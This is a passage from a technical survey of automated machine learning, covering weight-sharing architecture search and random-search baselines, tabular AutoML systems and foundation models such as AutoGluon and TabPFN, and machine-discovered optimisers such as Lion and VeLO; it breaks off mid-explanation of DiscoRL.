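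Rankings from shared weights are also unstable, so the network a search selects depends partly on when the search stops. In one search that *Deeper Insights into Weight Sharing in Neural Architecture Search* (2020) examined, agreement with the true ranking varied between 0.1 and 0.7 over the last ten epochs. *Fitting the Search Space of Weight-sharing NAS with Graph Convolutional Networks* (2020) describes a test on a small space of 46,656 networks. After 150 epochs of training, the shared weights were used to score 10,000 of the networks. They were then trained for 12 more steps, a tenth of an epoch, and used to score the same networks again. The two rankings had a *τ* of only 0.547, which means that about 23% of pairs had switched order.

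Zela and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search*, showed that DARTS can also fail more systematically, by filling its cells with skip connections. Such a cell computes very little, and the finished network performs poorly. The search probably favors skip connections because they have no weights to learn, so they are useful from the first step, while the convolutions beside them still produce noise. Skip connections also make a deep network easier to train, so their mixing weights can grow because they help the convolutions in the blend, even though rounding then removes those convolutions.

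### The same budget spent at random

Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, thought that earlier comparisons had put random search at a disadvantage. The new methods used shortcuts to score candidates quickly, while the random baselines trained a handful of designs without them. Li and Talwalkar gave random search similar shortcuts.

Their simpler version started training many random designs, stopped the weak ones early and trained the rest for longer. With about as much computation as DARTS, it reached an error of 2.85% on CIFAR-10, slightly better than the published 2.89% for ENAS. This cut random search's gap to DARTS from 0.53 percentage points to 0.09. Their other version used weight sharing without a controller or *α*. It trained the shared weights on randomly drawn architectures, then used them to score a random sample. In DARTS's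 own search space and with its final training procedure, this did about as well as DARTS on CIFAR-10. On Penn Treebank, a small collection of text for testing language models, it gave the best result of any architecture search up to then. Most of the performance evidently came from the search space and the fast scoring, with little added by the elaborate search strategies.

Li and Talwalkar also tried to find out which published results could be reproduced. They looked at 12 papers that had introduced new search methods at three leading conferences since 2018. Six had released the code for the search, but none had released the random seeds, so nobody could repeat any of the 12 searches exactly. Ten reported only the best architecture found, apparently from a single run, which may have been lucky.

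Sciuto, Yu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion the same year. *A Survey on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) reports that they found random search produced better recurrent cells, the repeating units of networks that read text word by word, than any other method they tried. *Understanding Architectures Learnt by Cell-based Neural Architecture Search* (2019) adds that the group's experiments pointed to weight sharing as a possible cause of ENAS's weakness.

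In *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019) ran eight search methods on five image datasets and measured each method's relative improvement over the average architecture in its own search space. If the average design had an accuracy of 96% and the method's design 96.5%, the improvement would be about half a per cent. This measure removes the advantage of a good search space or training recipe, because the average design benefits from both. Most of the methods performed very similarly and rarely did much better than average. The researchers concluded that most of the recent gains in accuracy had come from people's improvements to the training recipe. The ENAS result that had suggested typical designs were poor came from only one randomly drawn pair of cells in one search space.

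In their 2026 review, Shukla and colleagues nevertheless conclude that methods based on bilevel optimisation generally beat those that sample architectures. They compare results reported in the original papers, so differences in training recipes could account for some of the advantage.

Other researchers reduced the computation needed for fair comparisons by training the networks of a small search space in advance and publishing all the results in a table. A search can then look up each score, and anyone can repeat it with many seeds. Several more such benchmarks followed NAS-Bench-101, including one for language processing. *Neural Predictor for Neural Architecture Search* (2019) used NAS-Bench-101 to measure how far random search falls short of the best possible result. After 2,000 draws, the network it picked had an average test accuracy of 93.66%, with a standard deviation of 0.25 points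 between runs. A perfect search would have reached 94.18%, so a better strategy could gain at most about half a point. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* points out that most of these benchmarks cover cell-based convolutional networks for classifying images, so much of the later research tested its methods in the same narrow setting.

### How common good designs are

Whether random search succeeds depends on what share of the designs are good, and the total number of designs does not matter. If a fraction *q* of the space is good enough, then *n* random draws will include at least one good design with probability

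$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

A random search that draws 24 designs, as Liu and colleagues' baseline did, has a 92% chance of finding at least one good design if one in ten is good, and a 2% chance if only one in a thousand is. DARTS's search space has 10<sup>18</sup> designs, but people built it from operations and layouts that already worked, so good designs may be common in it.

Results from earlier papers, collected in *Agentic Neural Architecture Search*, show how much this matters. They were measured on datasets that other researchers created to be unfamiliar to architecture designers. PC-DARTS is a later version of DARTS. Bonsai-Net prunes a large starting network, and einspace builds networks from basic operations according to a grammar. The figures are errors in per cent.

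| Search space | Search | AddNIST | CIFARTile | GeoClassing | Language | Chesseract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARTS | PC-DARTS | 3.4 | 7.7 | 5.4 | 9.9 | 42.8 |
| DARTS | Random | 2.9 | 9.3 | 4.5 | 9.9 | 40.8 |
| Bonsai-Net | Pruning | 2.1 | 8.5 | 4.3 | 12.4 | 39.2 |
| Bonsai-Net | Random | 65.8 | 75.2 | 36.4 | 23.2 | 31.2 |
| einspace | Evolution from known networks | 2.3 | 37.2 | 4.9 | 2.1 | 38.1 |
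| einspace | Random | 33.0 | 69.1 | 30.9 | 13.0 | 38.5 |

In the DARTS space, random search and PC-DARTS each won on three of the seven datasets in the full comparison and tied on the other. In the other two spaces, random search usually did far worse, with Chesseract, a chess dataset, as the main exception. But when evolution started from scratch in einspace instead of from known networks, it lost to random search on four of the seven datasets, so the starting point may matter as much as the search strategy when good designs are rare.

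Bender, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?*, compared weight-sharing methods with random search on progressively larger and harder search spaces for image classification and object detection. Weight sharing did substantially better on some large, realistic tasks, though the result depended on the problem.

The system in *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* uses a language model to create the search space. The model first designs a complete network for the task, then divides it into up to 20 parts and writes up to eight alternatives for each. A conventional search then trains up to 160 combinations separately. Evolutionary search and random search each won on three of six tasks. Evolution won by larger margins, such as an error of 38.7% against 44.0% on Spherical, an image-classification task. But only the Spherical gap was larger than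 the standard deviation between ten repeats of the whole procedure, and evolution's run on that task was among the best of the ten. A gradient method related to DARTS had an error of 75.6% on CIFARTile, no better than guessing among the task's four classes, although the method had not been tuned for this kind of search space.

Random search did well here because the language model had supplied a space with many good designs. On CIFARTile, 160 random draws from that space gave an error of 11.3%, while 1,000 draws from einspace gave 69.1%. The language model also chose a better training recipe, which explains part of the difference. With einspace's recipe, the evolved network's error on CIFARTile rose from 8.5% to 18.0%, which was still about half the 37.2% that evolution had achieved in einspace.

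### How noisy the scores are

A directed search uses its scores both to decide where to look next and to pick the winner, so it benefits most when the scores are accurate. In *LLMForge*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) searched for small language models that run on phones and similar devices, looking for the best trade-offs between loss and model size. A separate network predicted each candidate's loss, and in tests it put about 79% of pairs in the right order. The measure of success was hypervolume, the area that the trade-offs cover on a graph of loss against size. Evolution reached 1.05 and random search 0.97. Evolution still reached 1.02 when limited to a narrower, conventional set of attention layouts, so the search strategy mattered more than the extra designs. However, the comparison used the predictor's scores, so some of evolution's lead may come from finding designs that the predictor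 overrates.

Random search did clearly worse than a guided method in *AUTOMEM* (Du, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). The method, AutoMem, designs long-term memory for language-model agents by choosing how to extract, store, retrieve and maintain information. A language model examines failed tasks, identifies which of these four parts caused the failure and proposes three new designs per round. On GAIA, a set of questions that require several steps of web research, an agent without memory answered 65.0% correctly. Most of ten random memory designs lowered that score, and the best raised it to 69.7%. AutoMem reached 71.5% after five rounds and used 55% as many tokens (the units of text that a language model processes).

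Random search had an advantage because its designs were tested on the full benchmark. When it instead chose its winner on a small batch of tasks, as AutoMem did during its search, the winner scored only 63.0% on the full benchmark. But noise can mislead a directed search too. When Du and colleagues ran AutoMem without its record of earlier rounds, its chosen design scored 57.9%, below random search. That design had scored 70% on the 50 tasks used for the search, but with so few tasks, chance alone gives a standard deviation of about 6.5 points.

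## Automated model building for tables of data: Auto-sklearn, AutoGluon and TabPFN

Companies, hospitals and laboratories keep much of their data in tables, with a row for each customer or patient and a column for each recorded fact. The usual task is to predict one column from the others, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. For about two decades the strongest tools were gradient-boosted decision trees, which add up many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the ones before it. These models train much faster than image networks, so automatic search became practical for tables earlier than for images. It also became widely used. *AMLB* (Gijsbers, Bueno and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey in which 69% of 307 practitioners had at least partly automated their choice of models and settings. The most accurate systems have since largely stopped running a new search for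 each table.

### Choosing the model and its settings together

Thornton, Hutter and colleagues (2012), in *Auto-WEKA*, automated two choices that users of WEKA, a free collection of learning algorithms, had to make: which algorithm to use and how to set its hyperparameters. They treated the two as one problem:

$$A^*_{\lambda^*} \in \arg\min_{A^{(j)} \in \mathcal{A},\; \lambda \in \Lambda^{(j)}} \; \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} L\big(A^{(j)}_{\lambda},\, D^{(i)}_{\text{train}},\, D^{(i)}_{\text{valid}}\big)$$

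Here 𝒜 is the set of algorithms, Λ<sup>(*j*)</sup> the possible settings of algorithm *j*, and *L* the share of rows the algorithm misclassifies. The sum describes cross-validation, which divides the rows into *k* equal parts, called folds, and trains *k* times, testing on a different fold each time. These are the familiar nested loops, with the choice of algorithm as one more setting. Many settings matter only if the search has picked a particular algorithm. For example, the number of trees matters if it has picked a random forest, a model that averages many randomly varied decision trees. Auto-WEKA's search space covered 39 algorithms and several ways of selecting columns.

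Auto-WEKA searches this space by Bayesian optimisation. In the version called SMAC, each step starts by fitting a random forest to the results so far, with the settings as inputs and the measured error as the output. For any untried configuration, the trees' average prediction gives an expected error *μ*, and their disagreement gives a standard deviation *σ*. The program then calculates the expected improvement over the lowest error so far, *c*<sub>min</sub>:

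$$\text{EI} = \sigma\,\big[\,u\,\Phi(u) + \varphi(u)\,\big], \qquad u = \frac{c_{\min} - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where *φ* is the standard normal bell curve and *Φ*(*u*) the area under it to the left of *u*. Suppose the lowest error is 10%. One candidate has a predicted error of 9.8% with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, which gives an expected improvement of 0.22 points. Another has a predicted error of 10.5%, but with a standard deviation of 2 points, and its expected improvement is 0.57 points. The program would train the second, because it has a fair chance of being much better, and a bad result would cost only one trial. It adds the measured error to its records and starts the next step.

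SMAC also picks every second configuration at random, in case the forest's predictions are misleading. A new configuration replaces the current best only if it stays ahead as the program compares them on one fold, then two, and so on. This saves time because a poor configuration can be dropped after one fold. It also gives some protection against choosing a configuration that did well on a few folds by chance. Thornton and colleagues tested the combined search on 21 datasets and found that it often did much better than standard ways of choosing an algorithm and tuning it.

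Auto-sklearn, from 2015, applied the same method to scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, with two additions. First, as Gijsbers and colleagues describe it, the system keeps a record of 208 earlier datasets and the models that worked well on them. It compares a new table with these datasets on 38 properties and starts its search from the best models for the 25 most similar ones. Second, after the search, it combines several of the models it trained instead of keeping only the best one. Customised versions of Auto-sklearn won two international AutoML competitions.

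### AutoGluon: a fixed list of models

In *AutoGluon-Tabular*, Erickson, Mueller and colleagues (2020) argued that such searches waste much of their time on configurations that no reasonable data scientist would consider. Their system, developed at Amazon, trains six kinds of model in a fixed order with preset settings: neural networks, two kinds of boosted trees, two kinds of random forest, and nearest neighbours, which predicts from the most similar rows. It uses its computing time to combine these models.

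AutoGluon first divides the rows into *k* parts and trains *k* copies of each model, leaving a different part out each time. This gives every row a prediction from a copy that was not trained on it. AutoGluon adds these predictions to the table as new columns and trains the same six kinds of model again on the enlarged table. This technique is called stacking. The second layer can learn, for example, that the neural network is reliable for some rows and the trees for others. Leaving rows out is essential because otherwise a model that had memorised its training rows would look perfect, and the second layer would rely on it too much. Finally, AutoGluon combines the second layer's predictions in a weighted average. If time remains, it repeats the procedure with new random divisions and averages the results.

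Erickson and colleagues measured each part's contribution by removing the parts one after another. They rescaled the loss on each dataset so that the best variant had 0 and the worst 1. The full system averaged 0.17. The average rose to 0.22 without the repeats, to 0.52 without stacking as well, and to 0.72 when they also removed the left-out copies. Without stacking, four hours of training usually gave worse results than one hour with the full system.

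Erickson and colleagues also compared AutoGluon with five other frameworks on 39 datasets, with a four-hour limit. AutoGluon beat all five on 23 datasets. It beat Auto-sklearn on 27 and lost to it on 6. They left AutoGluon's optional hyperparameter search off.

Erickson and colleagues compared the frameworks with people using 11 past contests on Kaggle, a website where data scientists compete to make the best predictions. Kaggle's server scored the frameworks' predictions against answers the researchers did not have. In a contest run by the retailer Otto, AutoGluon would have placed 42nd of 3,505 teams after four hours of training and 23rd after 24 hours. In the seven contests where all six frameworks ran successfully, AutoGluon beat 70% of teams on average, Google's commercial service beat 63%, and Auto-sklearn beat 48%.

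These percentages make the automated systems look somewhat better than they are. Gijsbers and colleagues point out that Kaggle entries range from serious attempts to random test runs, and that many do not beat a simple baseline. Most of the human results were also several years old, so the entrants had worked with older algorithms and hardware. AutoGluon's main technique, stacking in several layers, also came from human competitors. Erickson and colleagues say it had already won prominent contests, and one of the two winning entries they cite is from the Otto contest itself.

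### The AutoML Benchmark

Gijsbers and colleagues ran a broader test of nine frameworks on 71 classification tasks (predicting a category) and 33 regression tasks (predicting a number). Each framework had one or four hours per training run on a rented machine with eight virtual processors, and its developers helped set it up correctly. AutoGluon had the best average rank in almost every setting, though its lead over the runner-up was generally not statistically significant. Developers of two rivals, H2O AutoML and GAMA, helped write the benchmark paper and AutoGluon's developers did not, which makes the result more convincing. Most of the other frameworks were close together. All but one ranked above a random forest with a single tuned setting.

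Four hours of training gave only slightly better results than one. Gijsbers and colleagues suspect that the search spaces limited the other frameworks. If the best result requires stacking, a framework that cannot stack will not reach it no matter how long it searches. But the frameworks differ in so many ways that the benchmark does not show which differences explain AutoGluon's lead.

Failures were common enough to affect the ranking. Most occurred when a framework ran out of memory or time, especially on large tables. On two small datasets, some frameworks failed because they split the rows without keeping every class in each part. Ignoring failed runs would have rewarded frameworks for crashing on hard tasks, so Gijsbers and colleagues gave each failed run the score of a model that makes the same prediction for every row.

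The most accurate frameworks also tended to produce slow models, and prediction speeds differed by orders of magnitude. With six kinds of model, data split into eight parts, and two layers, AutoGluon would train 96 models, all of which could contribute to a prediction. Such an ensemble is hard to inspect. The benchmark did not assess whether users could interpret the models, although Gijsbers and colleagues consider interpretability very relevant in practice. The survey of practitioners measured adoption, which is weak evidence of understanding or justified trust.

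### TabPFN: one network for every table

TabPFN spares the user almost all of the search. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues trained a single network on about 100 million artificial tables (*Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, *Nature*, 2025). The network takes all the rows of a new table as one input, both those with known answers and those without, and outputs the missing answers without changing its weights. This is called in-context learning, and language models do the same when they learn a task from examples in a prompt.

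A program generates each artificial table from a random network of causes and effects. It feeds random numbers into the starting points and calculates every later value from its causes, using small neural networks, decision trees or other functions, plus some noise. Some of these values become the table's columns, and one becomes the answer to predict. Training hides some of the answers and adjusts TabPFN's weights to predict them. In theory, a model trained this way approximates Bayesian prediction, weighting the explanations that the generator could have produced by how well they fit the known rows.

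This training took eight GPUs two weeks, but it happens only once. In a classification test, TabPFN then took 2.8 seconds to outperform a combination of the strongest earlier methods tuned for four hours. Hollmann and colleagues used 57 datasets and rescaled the scores on each so that the best result was 1 and the worst was 0. In classification, TabPFN with default settings averaged 0.94, compared with 0.82 for tuned CatBoost, a leading type of boosted trees.

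The datasets had at most 10,000 rows and 500 columns, the limits that Hollmann and colleagues recommended for the model. Of the datasets on OpenML, a popular collection, 76% were below that row limit. Later versions handle much larger tables. *TabPFN-3.5* (Jäger, Erickson and colleagues, 2026) gives limits of a million rows and 6,000 columns for the version that the company Prior Labs released in September 2026. Anyone can download its weights, but commercial use requires a paid licence.

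### The ranking in 2026

TabArena, a benchmark with a public leaderboard, compares these systems on the same data. *TabArena* (2025) selected 51 datasets from 1,053 candidates and started with 16 models and about 25 million training runs. The leaderboard uses Elo ratings, as in chess. A random forest with default settings has 1,000 points, and a model with a 400-point lead over another is expected to win about ten comparisons out of eleven. The table shows some of the results that Jäger and colleagues reported in September 2026, with times in seconds per 1,000 rows.

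| System | Elo | Training time | Prediction time |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3.5 | 1866 | 1.8 | 0.44 |
| AutoGluon 1.6, non-commercial version, 4-hour limit | 1786 | 14.5 | 0.82 |
| RealMLP (a neural network), tuned and combined | 1474 | 2,951 | 11.97 |
| LightGBM (boosted trees), tuned and combined | 1404 | 417 | 2.64 |
| LightGBM, tuned | 1362 | 417 | 0.33 |
| LightGBM, default settings | 1178 | 2.0 | 0.14 |

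Search still improves boosted trees. Tuning raised LightGBM's rating by 184 points but took about 200 times as long as training with the default settings. TabPFN-3.5 was rated another 500 points higher without any tuning, and it trained about as fast as untuned LightGBM.

First place changes quickly. *LimiX-2* (2026), also from September, reports a rating of 1963 for a rival model of the same kind. *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (Qu, Hudovernik and colleagues, 2026) reports that its own model led the leaderboard of 19 October with 1962 points to LimiX-2's 1952. The two are effectively tied, since their margins of error overlap almost completely and each won about half of their direct comparisons, but Kumo Tabular made predictions about 36 times faster. The best tuned trees and conventional neural networks were more than 300 points behind even Kumo Tabular's smallest version.

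Part of these leads comes from running a model several times on rearranged copies of a table and averaging the results, as most such models do. A smaller version of TabPFN-3.5 fell from 1780 points to 1703 when it ran once instead of four times. *FTFM* (2026) describes a matched comparison in which five models each ran once on the same prepared table. Google's TabFM, one of the highest-rated models, had no statistically significant lead over FTFM in that comparison.

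Much of the remaining design work now goes into the program that generates the artificial tables. In *TabAbax*, Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026) improved the generator of an existing open model by hand, for example by making its category sizes as uneven as those in real data. The new generator alone added 228 points on regression tasks.

### Harder tables, and agents that write the code

TabArena's test rows come from the same pool as the training rows. In practice, a model may have to predict next year's sales, or work in a hospital that supplied none of its training data. *Beyond IID* (2026) presents BeyondArena, a benchmark of 142 datasets that includes such cases. In June 2026, the best open models of TabPFN's kind led on small tables with random test rows, but lost to conventional models on tables with more than 100,000 rows and on groups absent from the training data, such as a new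 hospital. The gap has since narrowed. Qu and colleagues report that Kumo Tabular leads BeyondArena overall, although its rankings are still weakest on these two kinds of data.

Results on medical records are also mixed. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), TabPFN-3 scored higher than XGBoost, another boosted-tree method, on three small datasets about diabetes, heart disease and breast cancer. XGBoost scored higher on two large collections of intensive-care records, by 0.819 to 0.792 on MIMIC and 0.792 to 0.759 on eICU. A hospital choosing a model would still need to test both on its own data.

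Language-model agents automate more of the job, because they can read a description of the task, write the code and correct it after a failed run. *MLE-bench* (2024) tests them on 75 past Kaggle contests involving text, images and other data. The best agent in 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview running in a program built for such contests, earned a medal in 16.9% of the 75. Agents did well where a standard approach worked, but had trouble finding their own errors. *Agent Laboratory* (2025) reported an agent that beat the median human entrant in six of ten easier contests with text or tables. *The FM Agent* (2025) reported another that did better on the full set of 75 than all the earlier agents it was compared with. These results predate the models of 2026, so they probably understate what agents can do now.

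Agents can also use the older tools. *MLZero* (2025) describes a system whose agents call AutoGluon, with a 30-minute limit, when the data is a table. The language model prepares the data and writes the surrounding code, and AutoGluon builds the model.

### What people still decide

The right way to test a model depends on how it will be used, which a program cannot determine from a table's columns alone. *Beyond IID* gives the example of two people with the same records of card payments. One wants to find past frauds for an investigation, and can test a model on payments drawn at random from the records. The other wants to block frauds as they happen, and has to test on payments made after all those in the training data. A random test would overstate the second model's accuracy, because the model could learn from payments made later than the ones it was predicting.

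Columns that leak the answer are a related problem. AutoGluon drops text columns in which no value repeats, such as user names, because they rarely help. This rule would keep a column of numeric case numbers, even if a clinic had assigned them after diagnosis in a way that revealed the answer. Finding such faults still takes human work. BeyondArena's organisers examined 1,128 datasets by hand and kept only 142. Many of those they rejected were duplicates or did not represent a real prediction task. The organisers had limited success when they tried to automate this work with AI agents.

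People also choose the measure of success. Gijsbers and colleagues scored tasks with two classes by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Halving every predicted probability would leave the AUC unchanged, so a model with a high AUC can still badly underestimate each patient's risk. A doctor who treats every patient whose risk is above 20% would need a different measure. Someone must also specify which groups to protect before a framework can limit unequal errors between them. Gijsbers and colleagues list fairness among the features their benchmark still lacked.

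## Machine-discovered training rules: Lion, VeLO and DiscoRL

An optimiser is the training rule that changes a network's weights. At each step it uses the gradient, which measures how the loss responds to each weight, to calculate how far to move each one. In 2023 most deep networks were still trained with Adam, which humans designed in 2014, or its variant AdamW. Google's researchers have searched for better rules. Their three best-known results are Lion, a program of a few lines; VeLO, a neural network that trains other networks; and DiscoRL, a neural network that sets the targets reinforcement learning agents learn from.

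### Evolving an optimiser as a program

*AutoML-Zero* (2020) started evolution from empty programs. The search changed programs at random, kept those that did best on small tasks, and eventually rediscovered neural networks trained by gradient descent.

In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) searched only for the optimiser. Each candidate program received the weights, the gradient, the scheduled learning rate and two variables for storing information between steps, and could combine about 45 mathematical functions. The search used AmoebaNet's ageing evolution with a population of 1,000 programs, all of which began as copies of AdamW. Each mutation inserted a statement, deleted a statement or changed one of a statement's inputs.

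Good programs were extremely rare in this space. Chen and colleagues drew over two million programs at random, and the best was still far worse than AdamW. In DARTS's search space, by contrast, random search had nearly matched the directed methods. Evolution also beat a search that tuned only AdamW's constants with four times as much compute.

The proxy was a tiny network that one TPU could train in 20 minutes, while the intended tasks were more than 10,000 times larger. Many programs fit the proxy too closely, so their scores on it kept rising while their scores on a task about 500 times larger fell. This happened early in half of 50 searches. Chen and colleagues therefore tested the best programs on a series of larger tasks, each about ten times the size of the last, and dropped any that failed to beat the baseline. The whole search took about 3,000 TPU-days.

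### From 21 statements to Lion

The winning program had 21 statements. Software traced which of them affected the output and found that eight did not. People then simplified the rest, removing one function because the next step overwrote its result and two others because the optimiser worked equally well without them. Three more statements squared a number *m*, took the square root and divided *m* by the result. Since *m*/√(*m*²) is 1 when *m* is positive and −1 when it is negative, a single sign function could replace all three.

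Two of the remaining statements mixed the new gradient *g* with a stored average *v*:

$$m = 0.1\,g + 0.9\,v, \qquad v \leftarrow -0.109\,g + 1.109\,m$$

Substituting the first into the second gives *v* ← 0.998*v* + 0.002*g*, an ordinary running average. Chen and colleagues described the constants as about 0.9 and 1.1, whose product is 0.99, and published Lion with 0.99. Their simplification changed the rule as well as its notation, because using 0.99 instead of 0.998 shortens the average's memory from roughly 560 steps to 100.

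The published version of Lion is

$$c = 0.9\,m + 0.1\,g, \qquad w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\big(\text{sign}(c) + \lambda w\big), \qquad m \leftarrow 0.99\,m + 0.01\,g$$

where *w* is a weight, *η* the learning rate and *m* the stored average. The term *λw*, called weight decay, pulls every weight slightly towards zero. AdamW stores two averages, one of the gradients and one of their squares:

$$m \leftarrow 0.9\,m + 0.1\,g, \qquad v \leftarrow 0.999\,v + 0.001\,g^2, \qquad w \leftarrow w - \eta\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}} + \lambda w\right)$$

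This leaves out a correction that matters mainly early in training and a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The table shows one step for two weights, without weight decay. Both have had gradients of about 0.02, but weight B now gets a large gradient in the opposite direction.

| | Weight A | Weight B |
|---|---|---|
| Stored average of gradients | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Stored average of squares (AdamW only) | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |
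| New gradient | 0.02 | −0.10 |
| 0.9 × average + 0.1 × gradient | 0.02 | 0.008 |
| AdamW's change, *η* = 0.001 | −0.0010 | −0.0004 |
| Lion's change, *η* = 0.0001 | −0.0001 | −0.0001 |
| AdamW's new average of gradients | 0.02 | 0.008 |
| Lion's new average of gradients | 0.02 | 0.0188 |

AdamW moves weight B less because its gradients are less consistent. Lion moves both weights equally far, and the unusual gradient barely affects its stored average. Because Lion takes every step at full size, it needs a lower learning rate, often a tenth of AdamW's. It also stores one number per weight instead of AdamW's two. In one case this cut the number of TPUs needed to train a Vision Transformer from 16 to 8.

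Chen and colleagues tuned the learning rate and weight decay of both optimisers. On ImageNet, Lion raised the accuracy of one Vision Transformer from 75.5% to 77.4%. The lead shrank to 0.65 points when they altered the training images more strongly, and for ResNet-50 it was only 0.11 points. They also trained language models with up to 7.5 billion weights on 300 billion tokens. The models trained with Lion predicted text no better than those trained with Adafactor, a relative of Adam that uses less memory, but scored slightly higher on question-answering and similar tests. Chen and colleagues observed that optimisers differ less when the data is plentiful and of high quality, which limits Lion's value for large language models.

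Researchers had used the sign function in optimisers before. Lion was new in using two different averaging rates, 0.9 for the step and 0.99 for the memory. A Vision Transformer reached at most 79.9% when trained with a single rate for both, compared with 80.8% when trained with Lion. Another evolutionary search, *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025), also produced sign-based updates but kept some of Adam's terms. Its trial runs lasted only 500 steps, so the result is weak evidence about long training.

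### VeLO: a network that trains networks

*VeLO* (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) replaced the formula with a neural network. For each weight, a tiny network with four units per layer takes in recent gradients and outputs the change to that weight. A larger network generates the tiny network's weights separately for each block of weights in the model. The larger network's inputs include the training loss and the fraction of training completed, so VeLO can behave differently early and late in a run.

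Training VeLO means adjusting its weights *θ* to lower *L*(*θ*), the final loss of the networks it trains. Ordinary gradients are unreliable here, because a minute change in *θ* can send a long training run in a different direction. Metz and colleagues used evolution strategies, which estimate an average slope from random changes:

$$\nabla L(\theta) \;\approx\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{L(\theta + \sigma\epsilon_k) - L(\theta - \sigma\epsilon_k)}{2\sigma}\;\epsilon_k$$

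Each *ε<sub>k</sub>* is a random direction and *σ* is the size of the shift. The method trains one network with *θ* shifted along *ε<sub>k</sub>* and another with *θ* shifted the opposite way, then moves *θ* towards whichever shift gave the lower final loss. Every term in the sum therefore requires two complete training runs. Meta-training ran for four weeks on 1,000 to 4,000 TPUs at a time, or about 4,000 TPU-months. This was about 40 times the chip time of the Lion search, ignoring differences between chips.

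Metz and colleagues hoped that many users would share the benefit. If VeLO halved the compute needed for training, it would have to replace 8,000 TPU-months of ordinary training to save as much compute as had gone into creating it. Their first results suggested that it could. VeLO beat Adam with a tuned learning rate on all 83 small tasks, and on about half of them Adam needed more than four times as many steps to reach the same loss.

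VeLO's developers also reported that it fell behind tuned optimisers on models with more than about 500 million weights and on runs approaching 200,000 steps. When they used it to train a language model with 8 billion weights, training was unstable and the model did worse than one trained with untuned Adafactor, even though the VeLO run processed four times as much text per step. In a reinforcement learning test, a simulated four-legged robot trained with VeLO learned only to stand still.

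Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023), in *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, compared VeLO with five standard optimisers at default settings on four larger tasks: classifying photographs, reconstructing medical scans, predicting clicks on advertisements and predicting properties of molecules. They scored each optimiser on how quickly it reached a target, with 1 for an optimiser that was always fastest. For targets on the training data, Adam scored 1.00 and VeLO 0.19. For targets on validation data, VeLO led with 0.71, compared with 0.49 for NAdamW, a variant of AdamW, and 0.24 for Adam. Rezk and colleagues suspected that VeLO did well on validation partly because it fitted the training data less closely, which helps when a network would otherwise overfit.

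VeLO also needed tuning after all, because the user has to enter the planned number of training steps, which changes how VeLO trains. When Rezk and colleagues entered the full number, VeLO reached the training target for molecules but not for advertisements. When they entered three quarters of it, the reverse happened. Four tasks are too few to settle the question, but untuned Adam clearly trained faster. This is strong evidence against VeLO's main claim, since VeLO was meta-trained for low training loss.

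### AlgoPerf, retuned baselines and Muon

Disputes like this are common because a new optimiser can look fast beside a poorly tuned old one. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) introduced AlgoPerf, a benchmark that measures how long each optimiser takes to reach a set result on fixed hardware. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (2025) analyses its first competition, in which the two winners, Distributed Shampoo and Schedule-Free AdamW, trained networks 28% and 8% faster than their baselines. Humans designed both. Five entries each came first on at least one of the eight main tasks.

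*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) retuned the baselines for language models and found that speed-ups shrink as models grow. The fastest alternatives trained about 1.4 times as fast as well-tuned AdamW at 100 million weights, but only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues designed by hand and published in 2024, was among the fastest.

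Muon treats a layer's weights as a matrix. Lion makes every number in an update the same size. Muon does something similar to the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. Take the averaged gradient

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Its singular values are 3 and 1. Lion's sign function would turn all four entries into 1, which gives singular values of 2 and 0, so the update would lose one direction completely. Muon sets both singular values to about 1 and gets

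$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The Lion search could not have found Muon, because its functions worked on individual numbers or treated whole arrays as long vectors. Chen and colleagues acknowledged that these functions were insufficient for advanced methods such as Shampoo, which, like Muon, works with matrices. People had designed the search space around familiar optimisers, and this excluded a better family of rules. Muon has also worked at a much larger scale than VeLO. In 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI used a modified version to train Kimi K2, a language model with about a trillion weights.

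### DiscoRL: learning what an agent should learn

A reinforcement learning rule must set training targets as well as the size of each step, because nobody tells the agent which action was right. Many human-designed rules train the agent to predict its future score and use that prediction to improve its policy. Suppose an agent expects 10 more points, receives 2, and then expects 9 more. Such a rule would raise the first prediction towards 2 + 9 = 11. Researchers call this bootstrapping because the target for one prediction includes another prediction.

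Evolving reinforcement learning rules as programs would be slow. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) notes that a single Lion search tested about 30,000 programs, and that each test in reinforcement learning usually needs a computationally demanding simulation. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), Oh, Hessel and colleagues instead used gradient descent to learn a rule from simple tasks. DiscoRL, a successor published in *Nature* in 2025, used the same approach with complex games.

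As Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), in *disco rl*, explain, each agent makes some predictions with no predefined meaning, which leaves the learning process free to find a use for them. A second network, the meta-network, takes in a short stretch of play, including the agent's outputs and rewards. It then outputs targets for the policy *π* and for two sets of free predictions, *y* for the situation and *z* for each possible action. The agent's weights *θ* change to reduce the distance *D* between its outputs and these targets:

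$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{aux}} + \sum_{u \,\in\, \{\pi,\, y,\, z\}} D\big(\hat{u},\, u_\theta\big)$$

The sum runs over the policy and the two sets of free predictions. In each term, *û* is the target and *u<sub>θ</sub>* the agent's own output. *L*<sub>aux</sub> covers some conventional predictions, including future score. The meta-network starts with random weights *η*, so its first targets are useless. To improve them, the system works backwards through several of the agent's updates:

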